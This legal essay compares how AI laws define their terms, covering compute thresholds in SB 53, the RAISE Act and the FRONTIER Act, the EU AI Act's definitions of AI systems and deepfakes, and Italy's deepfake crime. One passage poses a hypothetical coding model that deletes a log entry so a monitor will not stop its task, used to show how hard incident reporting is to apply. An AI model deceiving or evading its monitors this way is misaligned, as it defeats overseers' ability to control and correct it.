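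Nine days before the argument, the same appeals court temporarily blocked part of another California disclosure law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The court let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but not indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk. The judges in xAI's case could likewise distinguish between the twelve topics, since explaining how data serve a model's purpose takes more judgment than stating when the developer collected them.

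Some lawyers fear that a ruling for xAI (now SpaceXAI) would threaten AI transparency laws across the country, Transformer reported in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. That risk comes mainly from the speech claim, because a ruling that such disclosures need strict scrutiny would also apply to laws with much clearer wording. A ruling on vagueness alone would pose less risk, since a legislature could respond by specifying how much detail the disclosures must include.

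## Frontier models defined by computing power

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require AI companies to publish documents about their models, but they apply only to developers of a "frontier model". Both laws define this term by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A numerical threshold avoids most of the vagueness of the deepfake laws, but it can still cover the wrong models.

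### What the two laws define

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power. The law can therefore cover a company from the first day of a training run if the company intends to exceed the threshold.

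The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones.

A second test, based on revenue, defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A large one must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in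 revenue faces no civil penalty under the act for ignoring its duties.

"Catastrophic risk" means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
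- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model.

The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including the rule on what counts toward the computing power total. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and signed her negotiated amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had complained that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance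 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the revenue test replaced a compute-based definition of large developers.

Illinois has since copied both the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million test in a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted these three state laws in late October. It is unclear whether anyone has challenged any of them in court.

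### A federal bill with the same number

Congress may override the California, New York and Illinois laws. In June 2026, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that a draft federal bill could preempt them. On July 23, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three state laws as the bill's targets. The bill had not moved beyond committee by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

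Preemption would not get rid of the compute definition, because U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses it too.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line for a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the last calendar year | Revenue above $500 million in the last calendar year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
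| Usual maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Who can move the line | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from 2028 | The Commerce Department, but only upward |

The federal bill also shows that numerical definitions can contain ordinary drafting errors. It defines a frontier developer by reference to "subsection (l)", but its definitions are labeled with numbers instead of letters. A court could easily work out what the drafters meant, because L is the twelfth letter and the twelfth definition is "frontier model".

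### Counting to 10^26

The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Take a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

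6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a developer has used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, which is 10 percent below the threshold of 10^26. If the developer then spends 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total becomes 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. The California and New York laws clearly count these operations because both name reinforcement learning. They probably also count the operations used to generate the model's answers during that stage, since the total includes "computing for" reinforcement learning and not only the adjustments to the parameters. If three-quarters of the extra operations went into generating answers and those did not count, the total would be only 9.5 × 10^25 and the model would not be a frontier model.

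The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to computing power used in training, because in a "mixture of experts" design only some of the parameters process each token. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion of them at a time, the estimate for the first stage would fall to 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

Fine-tuning by another firm is harder to classify. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 10^25 of its own. The counting rule adds the original run to later modifications, so the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold, and the start-up used only a tenth of that amount. The firm that trained the original also stayed below the threshold, so on a literal reading the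 frontier model has no frontier developer.

California could reply that the definition of a developer refers back to the counting rule, which includes the original training run. But then a hobbyist who spends an afternoon fine-tuning a downloaded model already above the computing threshold would become a frontier developer. The literal reading seems better, despite the gap it leaves.

Neither law mentions distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". The student is a new model, not a modified version of the teacher, so the teacher's own training probably does not count toward the student's total. It is less certain whether the computing used to generate the teacher's answers counts. The same uncertainty applies to synthetic data, meaning training data that another model generated. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per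 token, so generating ten trillion tokens with a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^25 operations.

A developer can merge two models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computing power. The statutes refer to "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model", both in the singular, and do not specify which computing total applies to a merged model.

| Example | Narrow count | Broad count |
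|---|---|---|
| A start-up adds 10^25 operations to a downloaded model of 9.5 × 10^25 | 10^25 for the start-up | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| A developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25, partly on ten trillion synthetic tokens | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| A 100-billion-parameter student learns from ten trillion tokens written by a teacher of 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^25 with the teacher's answers, 3.26 × 10^26 with its training too |
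| A developer merges two models of 7 × 10^25 each | 7 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

SB 53 instructs courts to construe it liberally to serve its purposes, which favors the broad counts of computing power. That helps the state more with synthetic data than with distillation, because it is hard to argue that a developer trained the student model "using" computation that someone else did to train the teacher model, perhaps a year earlier.

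According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), companies also do not necessarily track the exact compute they use, and a developer could claim it had spread the compute over several models or wasted much of it. Most of these problems concern proof rather than vagueness. The rule itself is unclear about how to treat merged models, but this matters to few companies so far. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a developer whose single training run took 5 × 10^26 operations could not rely on that uncertainty, because the law plainly covers that developer.

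### How well compute still tracks capability

Legislatures use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, gives three reasons for using compute: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before they build a model, and data center operators may be able to verify it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the regulatory burden stays light because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and each does only one or two a year.

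Since then, the case for compute as a measure of a particular model has weakened, for two reasons with opposite effects. First, the largest training runs keep growing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest run two years from now would use sixteen times as much compute as today's, so a threshold that only today's largest run crosses would then cover many models well behind the frontier. Second, better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold also misses more and more models that can do what once required 10^26 operations.

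*Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four other ways to get strong performance from a model below the compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pre-trained model, reuse components of existing models, expand a model, or let it do much more computing when it answers a question. The last is the biggest problem for SB 53 and the RAISE Act because it requires no further training and so adds nothing to the compute total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the compute used in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

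Some evidence supports the computing-power threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* observes that large gains have usually come with about ten times more training. A company might therefore need about as much data and computing power to fine-tune an ordinary open model into a leading one as to build its own. This evidence addresses fine-tuning but not distillation, which the same paper describes as separating a model's abilities from the original training run.

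Compute also doesn't measure how people use a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers it a weak predictor of risk for that reason, and notes that models for different kinds of data need vastly different amounts of compute. A model trained only on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen with a small fraction of 10^26 operations. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover that model, because it falls below the compute threshold and may not be adaptable enough to count as a foundation model.

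On this evidence, training compute identifies companies with enormous resources better than it ranks models by danger. It is therefore useful as a first filter, and both *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and *Beyond Training* recommend using it that way.

Computing-power thresholds need to be adjusted, but legislators have been reluctant to let agencies do it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers the bill covered. Lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check this.

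The FRONTIER Act goes further by allowing an agency to change the threshold, but only to raise it. This makes the Act's instructions hard to follow, because the agency must set the threshold to cover the models that present catastrophic risk while taking into account better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it.

### Why a badly chosen number usually survives

A law that covers harmless models and misses dangerous ones may be bad policy, but it is seldom unconstitutional for that reason. American courts uphold an ordinary economic rule if the legislature could rationally have believed that it would serve a legitimate purpose. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court applied this test to a numerical proxy, a Massachusetts law that made uniformed state police officers retire at 50 because fitness tends to decline with age. Robert Murgia had passed a rigorous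 physical examination only months before he turned 50, and the state could have kept testing officers individually. The Court still upheld the law because a classification does not have to be precise to be rational.

The 10^26 line would easily pass that test. More training computation has generally produced more capable models, and a legislature may prefer an easy measurement to a difficult one. Courts also let legislatures address a problem one part at a time. SB 53's findings state that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need another law.

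The analysis would change if a court decided that the laws burden protected speech, because the state would then have to justify how closely they fit their purpose. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make developers publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, and xAI has challenged AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law, as compelled speech. Risk assessments involve more judgment than a list of datasets. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept on hold the part of California's children's online privacy law that required businesses to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The judges thought strict scrutiny would probably apply because the law made companies give opinions about harmful content.

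California can distinguish its frontier law. The assessments concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control rather than lawful material that a child might read, so they look more like safety information about a product. A developer also chooses its own methods and may redact trade secrets. If a court treated the reports as commercial speech, the law would have to pass only the *Central Hudson* test.

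A challenger would have an argument even under that intermediate test. Two companies with revenues of $600 million and $400 million could release equally capable models, and only the first would have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk. California would answer that the second company can less easily afford the work. That answer is sensible, but it justifies the exemption by cost when the law's stated concern is danger, and it might not be enough under strict scrutiny.

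### "Foreseeable and material risk"

The terms "foreseeable" and "material" in the definition of catastrophic risk are more open to a vagueness challenge than the computing threshold is. The definition gives exact figures for the harm but none for its probability. One developer might regard a one-in-1,000 chance that its model will contribute to a mass poisoning as material, while another might draw the line at one in 20. "Foreseeable" comes from negligence law, and "material" is a standard term in securities law, where the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. On that approach, even a small chance of more than 50 deaths would often be material. But judges applying these terms to a car accident or a merger can look to many earlier cases, and there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

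In *Johnson v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down as vague a sentencing clause covering crimes that present "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause required judges to estimate that risk for an imaginary typical version of each crime. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. SB 53 falls somewhere between the two, because the developer assesses a particular model that it can test, but the catastrophe is hypothetical.

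Neither state bans models that pose a catastrophic risk, so the phrase also has fewer consequences than its prominence suggests. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in a framework, and the state can penalize a developer that departs from it. A developer has little basis for claiming that it lacked fair notice of what its own framework requires.

This arrangement moves much of the vagueness from the statute into the companies' frameworks. A promise to "take appropriate measures" is harder to break than a promise to delay release until two outside teams have tested a model. New York's original bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, required safety protocols specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Hochul sought to change the bill for the sake of specificity, but the amended act drops that test.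 It requires large developers to describe their approach "in detail," which allows them to be less specific than the original bill did.

The uncertainty matters most in the definition of a critical safety incident. The definition includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. Suppose a coding model in ordinary use deletes a log entry so that a monitor will not stop its task. Reasonable engineers could disagree about whether this is a trivial shortcut or a reportable warning sign. The developer has 15 days to decide in California, and 72 hours in New York from the time it knows enough to form a reasonable belief. A company can protect itself by reporting too much, which has little downside because both states exempt incident reports from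 public records laws.

"Single incident" is also unclear, since a cyberattack might hit 20 hospitals over three months. So is "expert-level assistance", because "expert" can mean a graduate student in biology or someone who has spent a career on weapons. A court would probably accept all these terms in an economic regulation with civil penalties. The laws' ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk is even less vulnerable to challenge, because it exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

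Other drafts set different risk standards. New York's original bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That test is somewhat easier to apply but would leave out the unlikely disasters that worry legislators most. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private organizations would assess whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels" of mitigation, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is much looser than anything in the state laws because there is no common unit for comparing faster drug research with a small chance of a pandemic.

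The same bill would make it a crime to willfully violate an emergency order that suspends a model. Laws with criminal penalties normally need to be more precise, and the bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk only as a "present or impending" one. But each order must state what it restricts and how the developer can have it lifted, so the developer would know what it had to do before it could commit the crime. The bigger danger is arbitrary enforcement, since the Secretary of Commerce would decide which risks are imminent. A developer could contest that decision at a hearing and then in court.

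### Capability tests, spending and company-based rules

A capability test would measure the property legislators want to regulate. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Such a definition adjusts as the technology improves and would cover a distilled model that performs well, however little training it took.

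However, a developer cannot apply this definition before training, and whether it applies depends partly on what competitors release. A model that can help someone make a weapon drops out of the category once rivals get a year ahead, although it is no less dangerous. A fixed test of dangerous abilities would avoid that, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects that such tests miss failures nobody has thought of. It suggests using broad capability tests to recalibrate the compute threshold, which would keep the trigger predictable. California already combines the two approaches more loosely, since compute determines which developers the law covers and large developers then set their own capability thresholds.

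Research spending is a second option. A company knows its budget in advance, auditors have experience checking financial records, and the measure includes money spent on better algorithms or synthetic data even if no single training run is very large. The main objection is that total spending provides no information about a particular model. For example, a company could spend $1 billion on AI that steers delivery vans. It is also difficult to determine which spending to count. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "attributable to" AI development, training, security or evaluation, but does not specify how much of a data center's cost belongs to training if the same chips also serve customers.

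That bill adds a financial test to its computing-power threshold. To rise above the lowest tier, a company must be a frontier developer and have more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors but no revenue would stay in the lowest tier.

The third option is to regulate the company instead of the model. Once a developer qualified, by spending or some other measure, its duties would cover everything it builds, including distilled models, models it uses only internally, and systems that get their ability from extra computing at the time of use. Officials would rarely need to decide how to count the computing power behind merged or fine-tuned models. This approach also suits the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, many of which concern a company's security, governance and incident response.

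A company-based rule could burden a large firm's harmless products, because a company's size does not always indicate how dangerous its products are. Varying the duties with risk would avoid this, but assessing the risk would bring back the problem of judging individual models. The rule would also miss a small firm that distills a leading model for a few million dollars and publishes the result, though the compute threshold probably misses that firm too.

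## The EU AI Act's definitions and the demand for legal certainty

The European Union's AI Act also uses a computing threshold to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, but most of its duties depend on definitions written in words. The definition of "AI system" determines whether the act applies to a company's software. "High-risk" determines whether the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must test and document it and design it for human oversight. "Deep fake" determines which pictures, videos and recordings need a label. A large company that breaks the high-risk or labeling rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Legal certainty requires that the company be able to foresee whether these definitions cover what it does.

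### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". For explicit or implicit objectives, the system infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment.

The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July. The guidelines divide the AI Act's definition of an AI system into seven elements: a machine, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs and influence on an environment. Most of these exclude very little. A system has enough autonomy if it works out a result by itself, even when a person types in the data. Adaptiveness, the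 ability to keep learning while in use, is optional because the definition uses the word "may".

Inference is the element that separates AI from other software. Recital 12 of the act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It names two kinds of technique that count, which are machine learning, in which a system learns from data, and logic- or knowledge-based methods, in which a system reasons from facts and rules that people have encoded. The Commission reads "infers" to include the stage when developers build the system, so a program that learned from data before its release qualifies even if it never learns again.

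| Example in the guidelines | AI system? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A spam filter trained on emails that people have labeled | Yes | It learns patterns from labeled data |
| An early expert system for medical diagnosis | Yes | It draws conclusions from doctors' encoded knowledge |
| A chess program that searches through possible moves | No | It applies predefined rules and does not learn from data |
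| A standard spreadsheet or customer database | No | It follows fixed human instructions |
| A forecast that tomorrow will match last week's average temperature | No | It performs no better than a basic statistical rule |
| Machine learning that speeds up a physics-based weather simulation | No | It only makes an established method more efficient |

Some of these answers are hard to reconcile. Neither the expert system nor the chess program learns from data, and both apply knowledge that people wrote down. The Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI, and the chess program searches through moves. According to the Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), the examples "appear to lack an obvious underlying logic". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, criticised the guidelines more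 bluntly in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

### A bank's credit score

Suppose a bank uses logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to default. The bank's software takes records of past loans and finds the weights that best match who repaid and who did not. Suppose it produces this formula:

z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past year) + 2 × (debt as a share of yearly income)

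chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For an applicant with two missed payments and debts equal to half a year's income, z is −0.4 and the estimated chance of default is about 40 percent.

Under the text of Article 3(1), this logistic regression model looks like an AI system. It produces a prediction without further human help, and the prediction influences a lending decision. Its weights, 0.8 and 2, came from the loan records rather than from an employee. If a manager had instead written the rule "reject anyone with two missed payments", recital 12 would exclude it because people alone would have defined it. Logistic regression on labeled records is also supervised learning, which the Commission includes, giving as one example a fraud detector trained on labeled transactions.

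Paragraph 42 of the guidelines supports the opposite conclusion. It excludes systems that improve, accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that this excludes systems based on logistic regression. But the sentence could also mean that only software that speeds up such methods is outside the definition. The examples that follow it, about weather simulations and satellite bandwidth, fit that narrower reading. Under that reading, the paragraph would not exclude the bank's formula, because the formula doesn't speed up anything.

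The Commission's explanation adds to the confusion. The Commission concedes that these models can infer, but says they do not go beyond "basic data processing". A few paragraphs later, it defines basic data processing as involving no learning, reasoning or modeling at any stage, which cannot describe a method that learns its weights from data. The Commission also treats long use as a sign that a system is basic, although Article 3(1) does not mention a method's age.

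The score is probably covered. The act's list of high-risk uses expressly includes assessing people's creditworthiness, and banks have used logistic regression for this for so long that excluding it would remove much of what that entry describes. A wrongly rejected applicant also suffers the same loss whether the bank used a short formula or a neural network. The bank could reply that a short formula is much easier to check, so there is less reason to regulate it heavily. That is a sensible policy argument, and paragraph 42 gives it some support, but relying on it would be risky for a bank.

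### The list of high-risk uses

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product under listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, identifies their areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

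Annex III lists particular uses within those areas, which makes it more precise than the general formula in Colorado's repealed law. Under essential services, for example, it includes credit scoring but excludes the detection of financial fraud. Rinaldini stresses that a company's industry does not determine whether its AI system is high-risk. A manufacturer whose business is unrelated to AI may still have a high-risk system if it uses AI to filter job applications.

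Article 6(3) then exempts an Annex III system that poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence a decision. The exemption applies if the system is intended to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
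- perform a preparatory task for an assessment

"Preparatory task" is the loosest of these terms. Software that translates job applications prepares for a hiring decision, but so does software that picks the ten best applicants. The Act removes most of this difficulty by always treating an Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, reliability or economic situation. This definition covers picking the ten best applicants but not translating their applications. A tool that summarizes applications is harder to classify, since it might describe one applicant as "dependable" and leave out another's main qualification.

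The bank cannot use the exemption, because a credit score evaluates a person's economic situation. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated a German credit agency's scores as profiling in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). The formula is therefore high-risk if it is an AI system. If it is not, the act imposes no duties on the bank for it. Which result applies could depend on the disputed sentence in paragraph 42.

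The provider decides first whether its system is high-risk. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High Risk AI Systems* explains that the provider must describe the system's intended purpose clearly and unambiguously. If it claims the exemption, it must document its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and give national authorities the assessment if they ask for it. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. The act provides for fines if the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules or if it ignores the order. An honest mistake therefore carries less risk of a fine than a deliberate one, much as under a scienter requirement in American law, but correcting it may still mean redesigning a product that customers already use.

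### The Digital Omnibus and the draft guidelines

Companies now have more time to classify their systems. On June 16, 2026, the European Parliament approved a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The package took effect on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for Annex III systems, originally due on August 2, 2026, now start on December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

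The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's formal name, attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national systems for assessing products, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. Those reasons mostly concern how to comply, and more time does not make it clearer which systems the rules cover.

The Omnibus does, however, rewrite one definition expressly for clarity, that of "safety component", a term on which Article 6(1) depends. The legislators acknowledge in recital 7 that the original definition "does not provide the necessary clarity", and they feared it would extend the high-risk category further than the act's logic justified. Under the new approach, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems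 meant only for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or better performance do not count.

For example, elevator AI that detects a passenger in the doorway and stops the doors has a safety function, while AI that assigns elevators to floors to reduce waiting times does not. A provider might be tempted under the new test to describe a safety feature as a convenience, but the act determines intended purpose partly from the provider's instructions and sales material. A company that advertises its door sensor as protection for children would have difficulty convincing a regulator that the sensor merely improves the ride.

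Guidelines on the rest of Article 6 are also late. They were due by February 2, 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026), but the Commission published only a draft, on May 19. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the main terms and give practical examples. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the public consultation deadline from June 23 to July 23 and promised a final version by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted the final version yet.

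### Deepfakes of people, objects, places and events

The AI Act generally requires people to label deepfakes and does not ban them. Article 3(60) defines a deep fake as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

The AI Act's definition of a deep fake is much broader than the American definitions that protect a candidate or the subject of an intimate image. In May 2023, an apparently AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online and briefly unsettled the stock market. It showed no identifiable person, but if AI made it, it would be a deep fake under the Act because it resembled an existing place. An advertisement that shows a real hotel with an invented swimming pool would probably be one too. A portrait of a person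 who does not exist might not be, because it need not resemble any existing person.

The phrase "to a person" is less exact than the "reasonable person" test in the California and Minnesota laws. Read literally, it would cover an image that fooled one careless viewer. The Court of Justice would more likely apply EU consumer law's standard of the average, reasonably attentive person, but the text does not require this. "Authentic or truthful" is also uncertain in borderline cases. A real photograph sharpened with AI is no longer quite authentic but may be entirely truthful. A separate duty on providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way has an exception for standard editing, but the definition of a deep fake does not.

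The labeling duty in Article 50(4) is narrower than the definition of a deep fake. It applies only to deployers, a term that excludes people who use an AI system for personal, nonprofessional purposes. A newspaper or advertising agency must disclose that its deep fake is artificial, but a teenager who posts one of a classmate for fun has no duty under this article. If the deep fake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", the deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that does not hamper enjoyment of the work.

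Christopher Kohls's mock Harris advertisement would be a good test of the rule. He would probably be a deployer, because he posts political comedy under a professional name. The cloned voice resembles a real person's and sounds authentic. The video is probably also evidently satirical, because the script is absurd and the title contains the word "parody". A short notice in the description or at the end might then be enough, instead of California's oversized label. This argument is weakest on "evidently", since people disagreed about how obvious the joke was. The two parts of the rule are also in some tension, because the more evident the satire is, the less likely the work is to appear authentic. The lighter duty makes most sense for works that contain a convincing element, such as a voice, but that nobody would take as a whole for a real record.

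The labeling duty took effect on August 2, 2026. The Omnibus left the transparency duties generally on schedule, with a limited exception, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. On June 10, the Commission had released a final code of practice with practical steps for marking and labeling AI content. Independent experts wrote the code, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). It is voluntary, but Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated* (2026) predicts that it will become an important reference point for showing compliance. The code can reduce doubts about what a suitable label looks like, but which content needs one still depends on Article 3(60). The Commission has also drafted guidelines on the transparency duties, according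 to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

The EU defines AI output more closely when it bans it. The Omnibus added a prohibition on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Recital 12 limits the ban to realistic depictions of sexually explicit activity or of intimate parts, such as genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. An AI picture that puts a clothed politician in swimming trunks would therefore normally fall outside the ban, although Minnesota's law on nudification tools may cover it. A general image generator falls under the ban only if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. "Reasonable and adequate" is loose, but the recital lists measures that could qualify, including output filters, refusal training and systems for detecting abuse.

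### Italy's deepfake crime

An unclear definition is more serious in a criminal law than in a labeling rule, because it can send someone to prison rather than make a publisher add an unnecessary label. Italy's AI law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025 n. 132* (2025), created a crime that carries this risk. Since October 10, 2025, Article 612-quater of the Italian Penal Code has punished anyone who causes "unjust harm" to a person by giving, publishing or otherwise spreading, without that person's consent, images, videos or voices falsified or altered with AI systems. The material must be capable of deceiving people about whether it is genuine. The sentence is one to five years in prison.

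Rinaldini notes that sending a fake to a single person can be enough for the Italian offense. The offense requires intent, and actual harm must follow. These requirements make it more definite than California's AB 2839, which covered videos "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate. An Italian court assesses harm that has already happened, so the publisher's guilt does not depend on a prediction.

The Italian law takes its definition of an AI system from the AI Act. Picotti, in *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*, accepts that the definition is very broad but defends its use in criminal law because it describes what a system does, which a court can establish regardless of the technique the developer used. The uncertainty over the bank's formula matters little here, since programs that generate faces and voices are plainly AI systems. A separate drawback of requiring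 AI is that someone who makes an equally convincing and harmful fake by hand does not commit this crime.

"Unjust harm" is the weakest element, because the article does not specify what kind of harm counts. It could be lost money, a damaged reputation, distress or a lost election. Picotti recommends a very broad reading that is not limited to financial loss, but would require that the harm itself violate some legal rule, apart from the wrongfulness of spreading the fake. Italy's civil code uses the phrase in its general rule on compensation. It also appeared in the now-repealed crime of abuse of office, for which courts learned to separate an unjust act from an unjust result. These uses give judges some guidance, but a civil-law concept for deciding who owes compensation is a loose basis for imprisoning someone.

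Italian scholars also disagree about whom the article protects. Rinaldini treats the victim as the person the fake targets. Picotti thinks the article goes beyond traditional interests such as reputation and privacy to protect a new right not to be deceived or adversely influenced by AI, which belongs to whoever receives the fake.

A court's choice between these views could decide a case. Suppose a man publishes an AI video in which the head of a company announces its bankruptcy, and an investor sells her shares at a loss. The investor could be the victim on Picotti's view, while the natural victim on Rinaldini's is the head of the company. If the head of the company had agreed to the video, the publisher might be guilty on the first view and innocent on the second, because the article requires that the harmed person did not consent. The victim's identity also matters because prosecutors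 normally need the victim's complaint, though they can proceed without one if the fake targets a public authority because of its functions. Picotti asks whether the institution itself can be the person harmed in that case or whether an official must have suffered as well.

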